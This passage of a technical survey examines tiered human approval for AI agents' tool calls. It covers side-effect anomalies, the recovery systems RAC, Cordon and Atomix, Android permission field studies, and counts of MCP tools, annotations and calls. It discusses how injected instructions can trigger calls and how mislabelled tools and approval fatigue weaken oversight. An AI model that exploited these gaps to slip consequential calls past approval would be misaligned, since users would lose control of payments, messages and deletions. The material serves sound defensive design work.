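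The host could also look up the payment's status, or use a payment tool that recognises a repeated request and returns the original result. MCP's `idempotentHint` can indicate that repeating a call is harmless, but it doesn't supply an identifier for recognising the repeat. While the outcome is unknown, the host can count the 840 euros as spent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats uncertain effects this way so that the agent can't spend the same money twice.

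### Eight anomalies

Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways in which external effects can become inconsistent with the task.

| Anomaly | Example | What helps prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The host repeats a payment after a timeout and pays twice | An identifier for recognising the repeat |
| Missing effect | The host marks an unpaid invoice as paid | A reliable report of the outcome |
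| Orphaned compensation | The host issues a refund without knowing whether it paid | Checking the outcome first |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons the trip but can't return the flight | A working undo, or a hold before purchase |
| Premature externalization | The agent sends a job offer, and the manager then rejects the hire | Holding the offer until approval |
| Contaminated speculation | The agent invites guests to a room that another branch of the task reserved and then released | Tracking what depends on the reservation |
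| Conflicting externalization | Two agents publish incompatible changes to one document | A mediator that puts the changes in order |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it | Controlling when the supplier sees the offer |

Duplicated effects, missing effects and orphaned compensations come from uncertainty about an outcome. Residue, premature externalization and contaminated speculation come from the structure of the task. The remaining two come from contact with other agents or people.

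Phantom compensation is a particular problem for anyone who relies on undo. Suppose an agent orders 5,000 brochures from Halden Print and cancels the order an hour later. If Halden Print has already bought the paper, the cancellation doesn't return it. The host can't reverse that purchase because the agent didn't make it. The host could only have prevented the purchase by holding back the order.

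The catalog doesn't cover planning mistakes, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city, or tools with incorrect descriptions, so an execution can avoid all eight anomalies and still do the wrong thing.

### Four limits of black-box tools

Some of these problems remain however good the host is. Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits that apply when a tool is a black box, meaning that the host can only call it and read the response:

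1. After an ambiguous response, the host can't finish the task with a guarantee of safety unless the tool has a reliable way to establish the outcome. It can wait, but then the task stays open.
2. If two irreversible effects conflict and nothing put them in order, no general method can repair the result.
3. Once an outsider has acted on an effect, reversing the effect doesn't reverse the outsider's action.
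4. The host can't release several irreversible effects through different tools as a single unit. If one wire transfer succeeds and the next keeps failing, half the result remains.

The paper derives these limits from its definitions and leaves formal proofs to future work, though the first and fourth limits correspond to classical problems in distributed transactions. Removing the limits requires cooperation from the tool or control over who sees its effects, and MCP's annotations can't fully express any of the capabilities needed.

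### Atomix, Cordon and RAC

Three systems from 2026 try to add recovery around existing tools. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) logs every call. If a step fails and neither a retry nor an alternative tool works, RAC runs compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. A developer can specify that `cancel_flight` compensates for `book_flight`, either in the agent's configuration or in an added MCP annotation. Otherwise, a language model looks for a suitable compensating tool.

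If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. This keeps it from raising errors over harmless tools, such as one that prints text, but it is the wrong assumption for approval, where a tool without a known undo should keep its stricter tier. RAC was also unreliable in a test where the third of three flight bookings always failed and the agent had to cancel the other two. It succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4.

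Cordon focuses more on prevention. It puts the agent's file changes in a separate copy of the workspace and holds its messages and other outside actions in an outbox. Before releasing anything, Cordon checks the whole task, including where the data in each message came from. In 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent completed the harmful action every time, while Cordon stopped all 45 beforehand. Those workflows still produced 36 to 45 approval requests, depending on how the testers answered them. Cordon also can't protect against plugins whose effects it can't observe.

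*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats effects differently depending on whether they can be undone. A refundable reservation runs immediately, while an email waits until the whole task is ready to commit. Meanwhile, the agent receives a notice that the email is queued. In 500 trials where the task failed and the email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, while saga-style compensation let 400 through. With the email tool deliberately misclassified, 300 went out. Staging effects this way therefore still depends on someone classifying the tool correctly. It also doesn't suit a negotiation, where the agent has to send an offer to learn the other side's answer.

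Trofimov and Novikov compare the anomalies that each system aims to prevent, under its own assumptions:

| Anomaly | RAC | Cordon | Atomix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | No | Partly | Partly |
| Missing effect | No | No | No |
| Orphaned compensation | No | Partly | Partly |
| Uncompensated residue | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Premature externalization | No | Partly | Yes |
| Contaminated speculation | No | No | Yes |
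| Conflicting externalization | No | No | Partly |
| Phantom compensation | No | No | No |

Atomix covers the most, but its early reservations are still visible to the hotel or airline, which may react before the agent cancels.

### A test for lowering a tier

These failures suggest five conditions for lowering a call's tier. All of them should hold, because even a good backup can't reverse what a supplier has already done.

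Recovery must cover every effect of the call and preserve other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi add that the user or agent must already have permission to restore the earlier state without another person's help. A log that records the old value isn't enough if only an absent administrator can write it back.

A call's tier should be lowered only after someone has tested the recovery. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the documented undo for a Git commit lost the record of a merge in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The test therefore has to use the same software and settings as the real task. Testers should also decide who will perform the recovery, since *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that computer-use agents lacked both the tendency and the ability to recover on their own.

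Recovery must remain possible for longer than the longest time it could take someone to notice the error plus the time needed to restore the earlier state. If a service keeps deleted databases for 7 days but the user checks them every 30 days, a database deleted by mistake may be permanently gone before the user notices.

**The agent can't destroy the recovery copy.** A backup is little use if the agent's login can delete it along with the database. The same applies to a Git history in a folder that the agent can erase. The copy needs separate credentials, or storage that blocks deletion during the retention period.

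**Recovery must finish before anyone outside reacts.** If x is the time until an outsider first sees or acts on the effect, d + r must also be less than x. Deleting a production database may affect customers within seconds, so even a perfect backup doesn't justify skipping approval.

The host also has to confirm that the recovery copy exists before each call. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a call whose copy fails goes back to its stricter class. Applied to the office assistant, the test gives these results:

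| Call | Does it pass? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a private document with protected version history | Yes | Run and notify |
| Edit a price list that customers can see | No, customers may act on it | Preview first |
| Queue an email until 17:00 | Yes, until it leaves | Queue freely, review before release |
| Pay Halden Print | No, a refund depends on the supplier | Confirm amount and payee |
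| Delete an unused test database with a protected 30-day backup | Yes, if someone checks in time | Run and notify |
| Delete the production database | No, customers notice at once | Require approval or refuse |

The number of approval prompts this removes depends on the agent's work. Waghmare and Sufi simulated automatic copies before file additions in 2,158 recorded agent runs. Of the 59 additions, 15 qualified, and all 15 could be restored exactly. Fourteen of them were in runs with planted instructions, so in the ordinary runs the copies removed one of 1,904 approval prompts. They would probably remove more for a coding agent that mostly edits private files.

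## Field studies of mobile app permissions as a precedent

Smartphones have used tiered approval for much longer than AI agents have. The operating system grants some of an app's permission requests silently and asks the user about the others. Field studies can show how often apps request permission and how people respond, but they can't provide a false-negative rate because nobody knew which requests were dangerous.

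### Android's protection levels

Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* describes four main kinds of permission, each with its own protection level.

| Level | Example | What it covers | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Setting the wallpaper | Actions with very little risk to privacy or other apps | The system grants it at installation |
| Signature | Connecting to a VPN service | Functions reserved for related software | The system grants it if the app has the same signing certificate as the software that defined the permission |
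| Dangerous | Location, contacts, microphone | Private data, or greater effects on the system | The user answers a dialog while the app is running |
| Special | Drawing over other apps | Particularly powerful actions | The user switches it on in the settings |

App developers declare which permissions their apps need but can't choose the levels of Android's own permissions. Phone manufacturers can't change those levels either. Android Open Source Project's *9.1. Permissions* requires manufacturers to enforce every permission as documented, though they may add new ones under other names.

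Android's permission levels depend more on how private the data is than on whether the action is a read or a write. Android rates reading the calendar as dangerous and changing the wallpaper as normal, while a typical agent scheme would let the first run freely and log the second. Android also rates each permission by itself, which is why Kirin needed separate rules for combinations.

Android groups related permissions to reduce the number of dialogs. Sending and receiving text messages may belong to the same group, so a single answer can cover both a read action and a communicate action.

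### From installation to first use

Up to Android 5.1, users had to approve an app's whole list of permissions to install it. Android 6.0, released in 2015, moved permissions classed as dangerous to dialogs that appear while the app is running, often when the user first opens a feature that needs one. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions*, users could then refuse one permission and keep the app, or withdraw a permission later. Android 10 added the option to allow access only while the app is in use. Android 11 added one-time grants for location, microphone and camera, and began withdrawing permissions from apps that the user hadn't opened for a few months.

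If a user had accepted a permission at installation before the 2015 change, it stayed in force after the upgrade until the user revoked it. An "always allow" rule in an agent's host can likewise stay in force after it is no longer needed.

Apple's iOS asked for permission at first use before Android did, but about far fewer things. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) points out that in 2012 Android showed users 124 permissions at installation, while iOS asked about two. When an app wanted to send a text message, iOS showed an editable preview and sent the message only when the user pressed the send button. The same rule usually applies to tool calls in the communicate class.

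### What people noticed at installation

Felt, Ha and colleagues tested Android's installation screen in 2011 for *Android Permissions*. They surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others choose and install an app on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess, 4 looked at the permissions, 10 didn't look but knew the list existed, and 10 had never noticed it. Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it and had stopped. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app, which is close to the laboratory share of 4 in 24. The laboratory sample was so small, though, that the true share there could be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

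Only 8 of 302 people (2.6%) answered all three multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers contained at least one correct choice. So most people knew something about the permissions, but they often misjudged how much a permission allowed.

The large category headings caused many of these errors. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents correctly chose "Place phone calls", but 32% thought the app could charge their credit card. A host that labels its dialogs "transact" or "write" could mislead users in the same way, so the dialog should also state the specific effect, such as paying 840 euros to Halden Print.

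People also had trouble telling what an app could not do. When the researchers asked whether a familiar app could send text messages, only 9 of 25 people answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. To rule out text messages, a user has to know that a separate permission covers them, and Android had more than 100 permissions. Felt and colleagues recommended reducing the warnings to a list short enough to remember. This is a good argument for having only a few consequence classes, as long as each has a clear meaning.

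In the survey, 57% claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked for details in the interviews, 5 of 25 people could describe a case. Two of those five understood the permissions very poorly, so refusing an app is not good evidence of understanding its permissions either.

### Choosing the form of approval

Instead of using one kind of prompt for everything, *How to Ask For Permission* chooses a form of approval for each permission by asking up to five questions in order:

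1. Can the user undo the action with minimal effort? If so, grant the permission automatically.
2. If an app abused it, would the result be merely annoying? If so, grant it automatically.
3. Did the user start the action? If so, use a trusted control.
4. Can the user alter the action? If so, use a trusted control.
5. Does the action have to work without immediate approval? If so, show a warning at installation. Otherwise, show a dialog when the app needs the permission.

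A trusted control is a part of the screen that the operating system manages, such as a photo chooser or a send button, so an app can't fake it. A user who chooses two albums gives the app access to only those albums. This doesn't interrupt the user, because choosing the photos is already part of the task. When the system grants permission automatically, it records what each app does so that the user can reverse a change or remove the app.

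Felt and colleagues applied these questions to 83 permissions from several platforms and used a survey of 3,115 smartphone users to identify which ones people considered less severe. Under their scheme, a platform could grant 55% of the permissions automatically and handle 23% with trusted controls, leaving 16% for dialogs and 6% for warnings at installation. In the 20 most popular free iPhone apps, users would have seen an average of 0.25 dialogs per app.

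For the office assistant, the questions could give these results:

| Call | What decides | Form of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a private document with version history | Easy to undo | Run and record |
| Send an email | The user can alter the draft | Editable preview with a send button |
| Pay an invoice | The user can alter the amount and payee | Payment form with a pay button |
| Delete a database with no backup | None of the first four questions applies | Dialog |
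| Make the same deletion overnight | It has to run while the user is away | Approval in advance |

The third question is harder to answer for an agent than for a phone app. A phone's operating system can detect that the user pressed its button. An agent's user starts a task, but the model chooses the calls, and the host often can't determine whether a particular call came from the user's request or from planted text. It is safer to treat a call as started by the user only if the user pressed a control for that action.

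### What apps did out of sight

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, measured how often such dialogs would appear. They gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week and logged 27 million permission requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% of all requests came from apps that showed no sign of running, including the 60% of all requests made while the screen was off.

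Twelve Android permissions corresponded to the group that needed dialogs under the 2012 scheme. Apps used them for four kinds of action:

| Action | Requests per person per day | Requests that exposed data or sent a message |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the location | 10,960 | 4,639 |
| Reading text messages | 611 | 450 |
| Reading the browser history | 19 | 14 |
| Sending text messages | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 11,598 | 5,111 |

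Even if the phone asked only about the requests in the last column, the user would get a dialog every 17 seconds, day and night. The earlier estimate of 16% was a share of permission types, and a few types can account for a huge number of requests. A designer who counts the tools that need approval, rather than the calls to those tools, can likewise underestimate how often an agent's user will be prompted.

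Nearly all of these requests were reads. A rule that covered only sending messages would have produced 8 prompts a day, which supports the usual practice of letting agents read without approval. But the participants objected to many of the reads. At the end of the week, the researchers showed them screenshots taken at the moment of a request and asked whether they would have prevented it. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and together the participants would have blocked 149 of 423 (35%). In 79 cases they thought the app didn't need the data for its task, and in 49 they considered the data sensitive.

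The researchers chose a varied sample of apps and permissions, so the 35% cannot be applied to all 27 million requests. Refusing also had no downside for the participants, since the request was already in the past. Wijesekera and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which denying apps data or giving them false data broke functions in a third of the apps tested.

The measurements also show a weakness of asking only at first use. A user may reasonably let an app read the phone's location while looking at a map, but not expect it to continue when the screen is off. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, a 2017 follow-up, proposed software that asks again only when the circumstances have changed. The most useful signals collected for the study were which app was in the foreground and whether the requesting app was visible.

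An agent's circumstances change too. A host that already tracks what has entered the session could use that record in the same way. For example, it could suspend an "always allow" permission for `send_email` once the office assistant has read a stranger's web page.

### How people answer dialogs in daily use

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded the actual permission decisions of 1,719 people in 10 countries and regions, who ran a monitoring app on their own phones for 30 days. They made about 36,000 decisions and refused 16.7% of the requests. That is less than half the 35% in the earlier study, but the two studies covered different people and permissions, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between stated preferences and behaviour. The average refusal rate ranged from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong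 Kong.

After about 30% of the decisions, the monitoring app asked participants whether they had expected the request. They refused 12.2% of expected requests and 26.9% of unexpected ones, which means they approved almost three-quarters of the requests that surprised them. This is a warning for hosts that expect users to notice an injected call because it looks out of place. However, an agent's dialog can show a payee and an amount, which gives the user more to check than a phone's general request for access to contacts.

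People refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation from the app and 15.4% of those without one. The comparison is less convincing because the 7.1% leaves out 540 other refusals, in which people pressed a button such as "Not Now" in the app's own explanation. Pressing such a button can stop the system's dialog from appearing. If the 7.1% is a share of the 1,804 explained requests that Cao and colleagues counted, adding the 540 would raise it to roughly 28%.

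The participants often wanted narrower approvals. They would have preferred a temporary grant for 24% of the requests they approved, and on Android 10 they limited two-thirds of location grants to when the app was in use. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), a study of 157 people, participants were not comfortable with 10% of the permissions they had granted. An agent's host could similarly offer approval for one call or one task, so that users don't have to choose between refusing and "always allow".

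### What carries over to agent tools

Android can let developers declare their own apps' permissions because the operating system blocks an app from using anything protected by a permission it hasn't declared, whereas MCP's annotations have no such enforcement. Android apps can still get more access than they need by declaring extra permissions, and Wijesekera and colleagues cite an analysis in which roughly a third of the apps tested declared too many.

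Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, attribute the difference to where the checks take place. Android checks permissions at fixed points in the operating system, regardless of how the developer wrote the app, whereas each MCP server defines and enforces its own authorization. They judged 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) insecure because the servers either didn't check authorization or stored one approval and reused it for later calls. Reuse is riskier here than on a phone because an Android permission belongs to one app, while some of these servers would apply an approval given through one agent to calls from another.

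MCP servers also often run on the user's own computer with few restrictions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, examined the code of 2,562 MCP applications and contrasted them with Android and iOS apps, which the operating system isolates from one another.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adds part of Android's approach to existing servers. Each server gets a manifest listing the files, network connections and other resources it may use, and a separate program confines the server to that list. The system blocked most of the threats in tests with malicious servers and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. Developers who reviewed manifests for their own servers confirmed that the manifest vocabulary covered every capability they needed. So although agent tools can have any purpose, a fairly short list may describe the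 resources they use, much as it does on a phone.

But the resources a tool uses don't determine its consequence class. `pay_invoice` and a tool that checks the balance may both need only a connection to the bank. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't prevent misuse within the permissions granted. Android has the same gap, since it has no permission that separates viewing a bank account from transferring money out of it. The phone studies therefore provide evidence about private data and repeated prompts, but little about payments or about deletions on someone else's server.

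Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, extend the comparison to the whole agent. They treat the model as an untrusted user, its tools as system calls (requests to the operating system), and the software that runs the agent as the system's core. In the four agents they tested, trusted and untrusted text shared the model's context, and the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input. They conclude that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of these weaknesses, but some agent capabilities remain insecure by design.

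Users can extend these agents with skills, which are packages of instructions for doing a task. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. A user who approves a skill at installation may therefore know less about what it will do than an Android user did about an app in 2011, when the installation screen at least listed what the app could access.

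## Counts of tools, declared classes and calls in use

An approval scheme for agents has to suit the tools people install and the calls their agents make. Researchers have counted the tools developers publish and users download, the labels developers attach to them, and the calls agents send. These counts measure different things, so their results can differ widely without contradicting each other. In one study, tools that act on their environment account for 65% of downloads. In another, developers declare about 3% of tools destructive, and in a third, 0.8% of calls appear irreversible.

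These figures can all be right because they count different things. Suppose a mail server has nine tools that read messages and one that deletes them, so 10% of its tools can delete. If 1,000 people install the server, a count based on downloads may include 1,000 uses of the deletion tool, even if no agent ever calls it. If their agents make 50,000 calls and 20 of those delete a message, deletions are 0.04% of calls. If the server's author left the annotations blank, a count of declared classes includes no destructive tools.

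### Tools published and downloaded

Stein's study at the UK government's AI Security Institute covers 177,436 MCP tools and compares what developers publish with what people download. A language model sorted the tools by function into NIST's groups of perception, reasoning and action, and labelled each server as narrow or general-purpose. The download figures come from the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages.

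| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, November 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (overlaps with the rows above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The blog post accompanying Stein's paper gives the starting share as 24%, but the paper gives 27% throughout. Either figure is a weak baseline because few people used MCP in November 2024. The servers had about 80,000 downloads in January 2025 and 14 million in February 2026.

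General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period, largely because people installed tools for controlling browsers and computers. Tools that can act were involved in 94% of general-purpose server downloads. The general-purpose share matters more for approval than the growth in action tools, because about half of downloads are hard to fit into a scheme with one class per tool. However, the measurement is rougher, as human raters agreed with the model's general-purpose label for 72% of servers, compared with 81% of tools for the split into perception, reasoning and action.

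Servers that can handle payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later, according to the blog post. The paper counts 47 at the start and 1,578 by February 2026, a 34-fold increase. Published tools of all kinds grew 36-fold in the same 13 months, so payment servers seem to have grown about as fast as tools overall. The paper describes these servers as able to execute payments, but its chart caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments", so the total may include some that only show invoices or create payment links.

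Downloads are also a poor measure of calls. Stein found download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The data leave out servers that run remotely, cached copies, and the ready-made connectors that people add to chat applications. Each download counts as one use of every tool on the server, so downloading a server with 50 tools adds ten times as many uses as downloading one with five. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

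Stein suggests that future studies could split the broad "action" category by how reversible or consequential the actions are, which is the information an approval rule needs.

### What authors declare

Trofimov and Novikov counted the annotations that servers send to hosts. They took a copy of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and asked all 9,234 remote servers in it for their tool lists. The 4,838 servers that returned at least one tool listed 98,291 tools in total, and almost all the others failed to connect.

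One publisher, Pipeworx, raises the overall annotation rates. It supplies 44,227 of the tools, or 45%, and fills in all four of MCP's hints on every one. Across all tools, 74.0% have at least one hint and 61.7% have all four. The most common set of values (read-only, not destructive, idempotent and open-world) is Pipeworx's template. It covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% of those from other publishers.

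| Measure | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Usable destructive-or-not label | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The share of MCP tools with annotations therefore depends heavily on whether one company's template is counted 44,227 times. The two rows about destructive tools barely change either way, so they are the more useful findings.

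`destructiveHint` is present on 65.8% of tools, but it has no meaning on a tool that is also marked read-only, so it applies to only 12.9% of tools. Most of the other 87% are still classified, because 52.8% of all tools have the hint and are marked read-only, which declares that they change nothing. The gap is the remaining third or so, most of which have no hints at all.

A host that applied MCP's defaults would treat every tool without hints as destructive. It would therefore treat at least 29% of tools as destructive, counting the 26.0% with no hints and the 3.1% declared destructive. Without the largest publisher, the figure is at least 50%.

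Yao and colleagues roughly estimated how many tools are destructive. Two people read the code of 40 randomly drawn repositories and judged 319 (21%) of the 1,519 tools they listed to be destructive. In a separate check, the annotators disagreed about five of 60 tools, all of them borderline actions such as renaming a project. Leaving out such actions would shrink the destructive group by about 12%. The 21% isn't directly comparable with the census's 3.1%, because the census covered remote servers rather than code repositories, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many destructive tools aren't labeled as such.

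### Smaller samples of annotations

The census covers only remote servers. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that run on the user's own computer. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 JavaScript packages in the registry and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a login. The 195 that worked offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations.

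Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. This suggests that annotation is usually decided for a whole server, perhaps by a template or a code generator, so the presence of a hint is weak evidence that somebody thought about that particular tool. Even so, in the census, 76.7% of the servers with several tools and at least one hint used more than one combination of hint values.

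Afsar also ran the same software on a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers, where only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, and concluded that studies of well-known servers make the situation look better than it is. However, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, found annotations on only 325 (17.5%) of 1,856 tools from 100 highly starred servers on GitHub. About 65% of the tool descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned any security restriction or guidance against misuse.

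| Sample | Tools | Tools with no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar's random local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Highly starred GitHub servers | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The last sample is probably also the oldest, because its researchers were gathering vulnerability reports in February 2026. Some of its servers may have added annotations since then. Any of these figures can become outdated quickly, as the official registry grew from 16,548 to 24,135 servers in the 39 days between Afsar's two counts.

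### Where the description and the code disagree

A label is useful only if it is true, and a census of tool lists can't test that because it records what the author wrote and doesn't examine the code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the names, argument schemas and written descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. The tools came from 2,214 servers written in Python. The study didn't cover annotations, but an author who misdescribes a tool may well mislabel it too.

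Their software gathers the code that runs when an agent calls a tool, including helper functions up to three steps away. It then asks a language model whether the tool's description matches the code and, in a separate prompt, whether it conflicts with the code. If the answers contradict each other, a third prompt decides. Asking both questions corrects for a bias in the model. When the researchers used only the first question, the model missed more than half of the real mismatches in a test set, and with only the second, it raised many false alarms.

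The software found mismatches in 1,907 tools, which is 9.9% of all the tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a usable description to compare. Mismatched tools appeared on 35% of the servers, although 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

These figures are probably a little low. The researchers checked 200 tools that the software had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches. The software caught 97% of the mismatches in this evenly divided sample. But in the full collection it passed about eight tools for every one it flagged, so the sample understates the share of mismatches it missed. If the same proportion of all 15,123 passed tools is mismatched, the software missed about 380. The true total would then be around 2,200, or 13% of tools with descriptions, and the software would have caught about 83% of them. This estimate is rough because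 it is based on only five missed mismatches.

Most mismatches don't change a tool's consequence class. The largest group, 35.4%, consists of tools that promise more than they do, such as one that claims to search local and cloud files but searches only local ones. Such a tool may waste the user's time without doing anything unexpected. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8% of the cases, or about 470 tools. That is just under 3% of the tools with descriptions, though some tools in the other groups may have side effects too. Some real examples show how a host could choose the wrong approval rule:

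| What the description promises | What the code does | Class from the description | Class from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts a local PDF to text | Uploads the PDF to an outside service | Read or write | Communicate |
| Runs queries safely on a salaries database | Runs any database command and saves the changes | Read | Read, write or destroy |
| Asks the user before submitting an order to an exchange | Submits the order without asking | Transact, already confirmed | Transact, unconfirmed |
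| Repeats a message | Adds a secret key to the reply | Read | Read, with sensitive data |

The exchange order may be the most dangerous of these for tiered approval, because a designer who trusted the description might reasonably leave out the host's own prompt. Shi, Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the developers meant to deceive. Code can change while its description stays the same, and some descriptions advertise features that the developer planned but never built.

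### From lists of tools to behaviour

Even a complete list of accurately labelled tools wouldn't show which tools agents call, how often, with what arguments, or whether anyone approves the calls. Public lists also leave out companies' internal tools, some of which may have access to payroll or production systems.

*Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of advertising in tool results, called tools as well as counting them. Its November 2026 census lists 1,179,788 tools on 98,542 servers, counting a tool once for each server that offers it. The total is twelve times the July figure, but the researchers also searched software packages and web hostnames, so the increase doesn't measure four months' growth. To avoid causing harm, they called only tools that seemed safe. A host that lets reads run without approval needs the same distinction. Of all the tools listed, 39.3% qualified, 303,665 by their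 annotations and another 159,886 by their names. The team called 355,460 of these, and 214,186 returned a usable result.

This shows that many advertised tools work, but the researchers chose the calls and avoided those that might need approval. Finding out which calls agents make requires records of real use, which the companies that run the models are best placed to collect.

### Calls that agents made

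*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call using the surrounding context. It appeared that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

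With almost a million calls, sampling error is negligible, so the main uncertainty is in the labels. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human oversight as upper bounds. However, a customer's software may add a review step that doesn't appear in the context Claude can read.

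The 80% and the 0.8% also can't be combined to show how many irreversible calls came from agents without safeguards, because Anthropic didn't publish the overlap. The sample contains about 8,000 irreversible calls, and if safeguards were equally common everywhere, about 1,600 of those would have come from agents without any. The real number could be much lower if developers protect their riskiest tools first, or higher if they don't. Anthropic did find that humans were involved in 67% of calls in the most complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest.

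The sample over-represents agents that make many calls. A coding agent that edits a file 200 times has 200 times as many chances to appear in it as an agent that sends one wire transfer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and most changes to code are easy to reverse. The data come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic couldn't separate real work from tests and simulations.

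### Risk scores that cut across the classes

Claude also scored each call's risk from 1, where an error would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic grouped similar calls and published average scores for the groups with especially high risk or autonomy. Four of them fit the consequence classes fairly well:

| Group of calls | Class | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
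| Retrieving patients' medical records | Read | 4.4 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | Write | 3.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency without supervision | Transact | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | Communicate | 1.7 |

The usual rules would allow the medical records to be read without a prompt and require approval for every trade, yet Claude rated the records as twice the risk. Both judgements can be reasonable, because a confirmation dialog suits a trade, while the danger with medical records is that the wrong person sees them, which an access rule can address better than a prompt. But a designer who treats the classes as a ranking of risk, with reads at the bottom, would leave the records unprotected.

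The scores are too crude to replace the classes. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level and recommends using the scores only to compare actions. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were executed, and trades with imaginary money would deserve a low score. The comparison shows that a read can be riskier than a transaction in context, but it provides little evidence about the typical read or trade.

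### Prompts per 10,000 calls

If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, 10,000 calls include 80 irreversible ones and 9,920 reversible ones. A perfect check for irreversible calls would produce 80 prompts. An imperfect check would also flag some of the reversible calls.

Suppose a check catches 90% of irreversible calls and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The number of prompts per 10,000 calls is

prompts = 80 × 0.9 + 9,920 × f

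| Reversible calls flagged (f) | Prompts about irreversible calls | Other prompts | Total | Share about irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 0 | 72 | 100% |
| 1% | 72 | 99 | 171 | 42% |
| 5% | 72 | 496 | 568 | 13% |
| 10% | 72 | 992 | 1,064 | 7% |

At least half of the prompts would concern irreversible calls only if the check flagged no more than about 0.7% of other calls. In every row, the check also lets 8 irreversible calls through without a prompt.

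Most irreversible calls are ones the user wants, so harmful ones are rarer still. If 2% of them were mistakes, 10,000 calls would contain 1.6 harmful irreversible calls. With f at 5%, the user would see about one harmful call in every 400 prompts. A user who approved every prompt without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's own figure, since a model produced it. If Claude had wrongly labelled 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about 50 of the 80 would be errors. If it had missed half of the irreversible calls, the true number would be about 160, or lower if some of the 80 were mislabelled.

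An average over all of Anthropic's customers is also a poor guide to any single agent. In the office assistant's hypothetical month, emails, payments and deletions made up 100 of 1,000 calls. If all of them count as irreversible, the rate is 10%. A check that caught 90% of these and flagged 5% of the rest would produce 1,350 prompts per 10,000 calls. That is more than twice as many as the average user of the same check would see, but only a third would be for calls that were not irreversible, compared with 87% for the average user. A designer should therefore log a few weeks of the agent's own calls before deciding how many false alarms its users can tolerate.

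## Who should declare a tool's class and who should act on it

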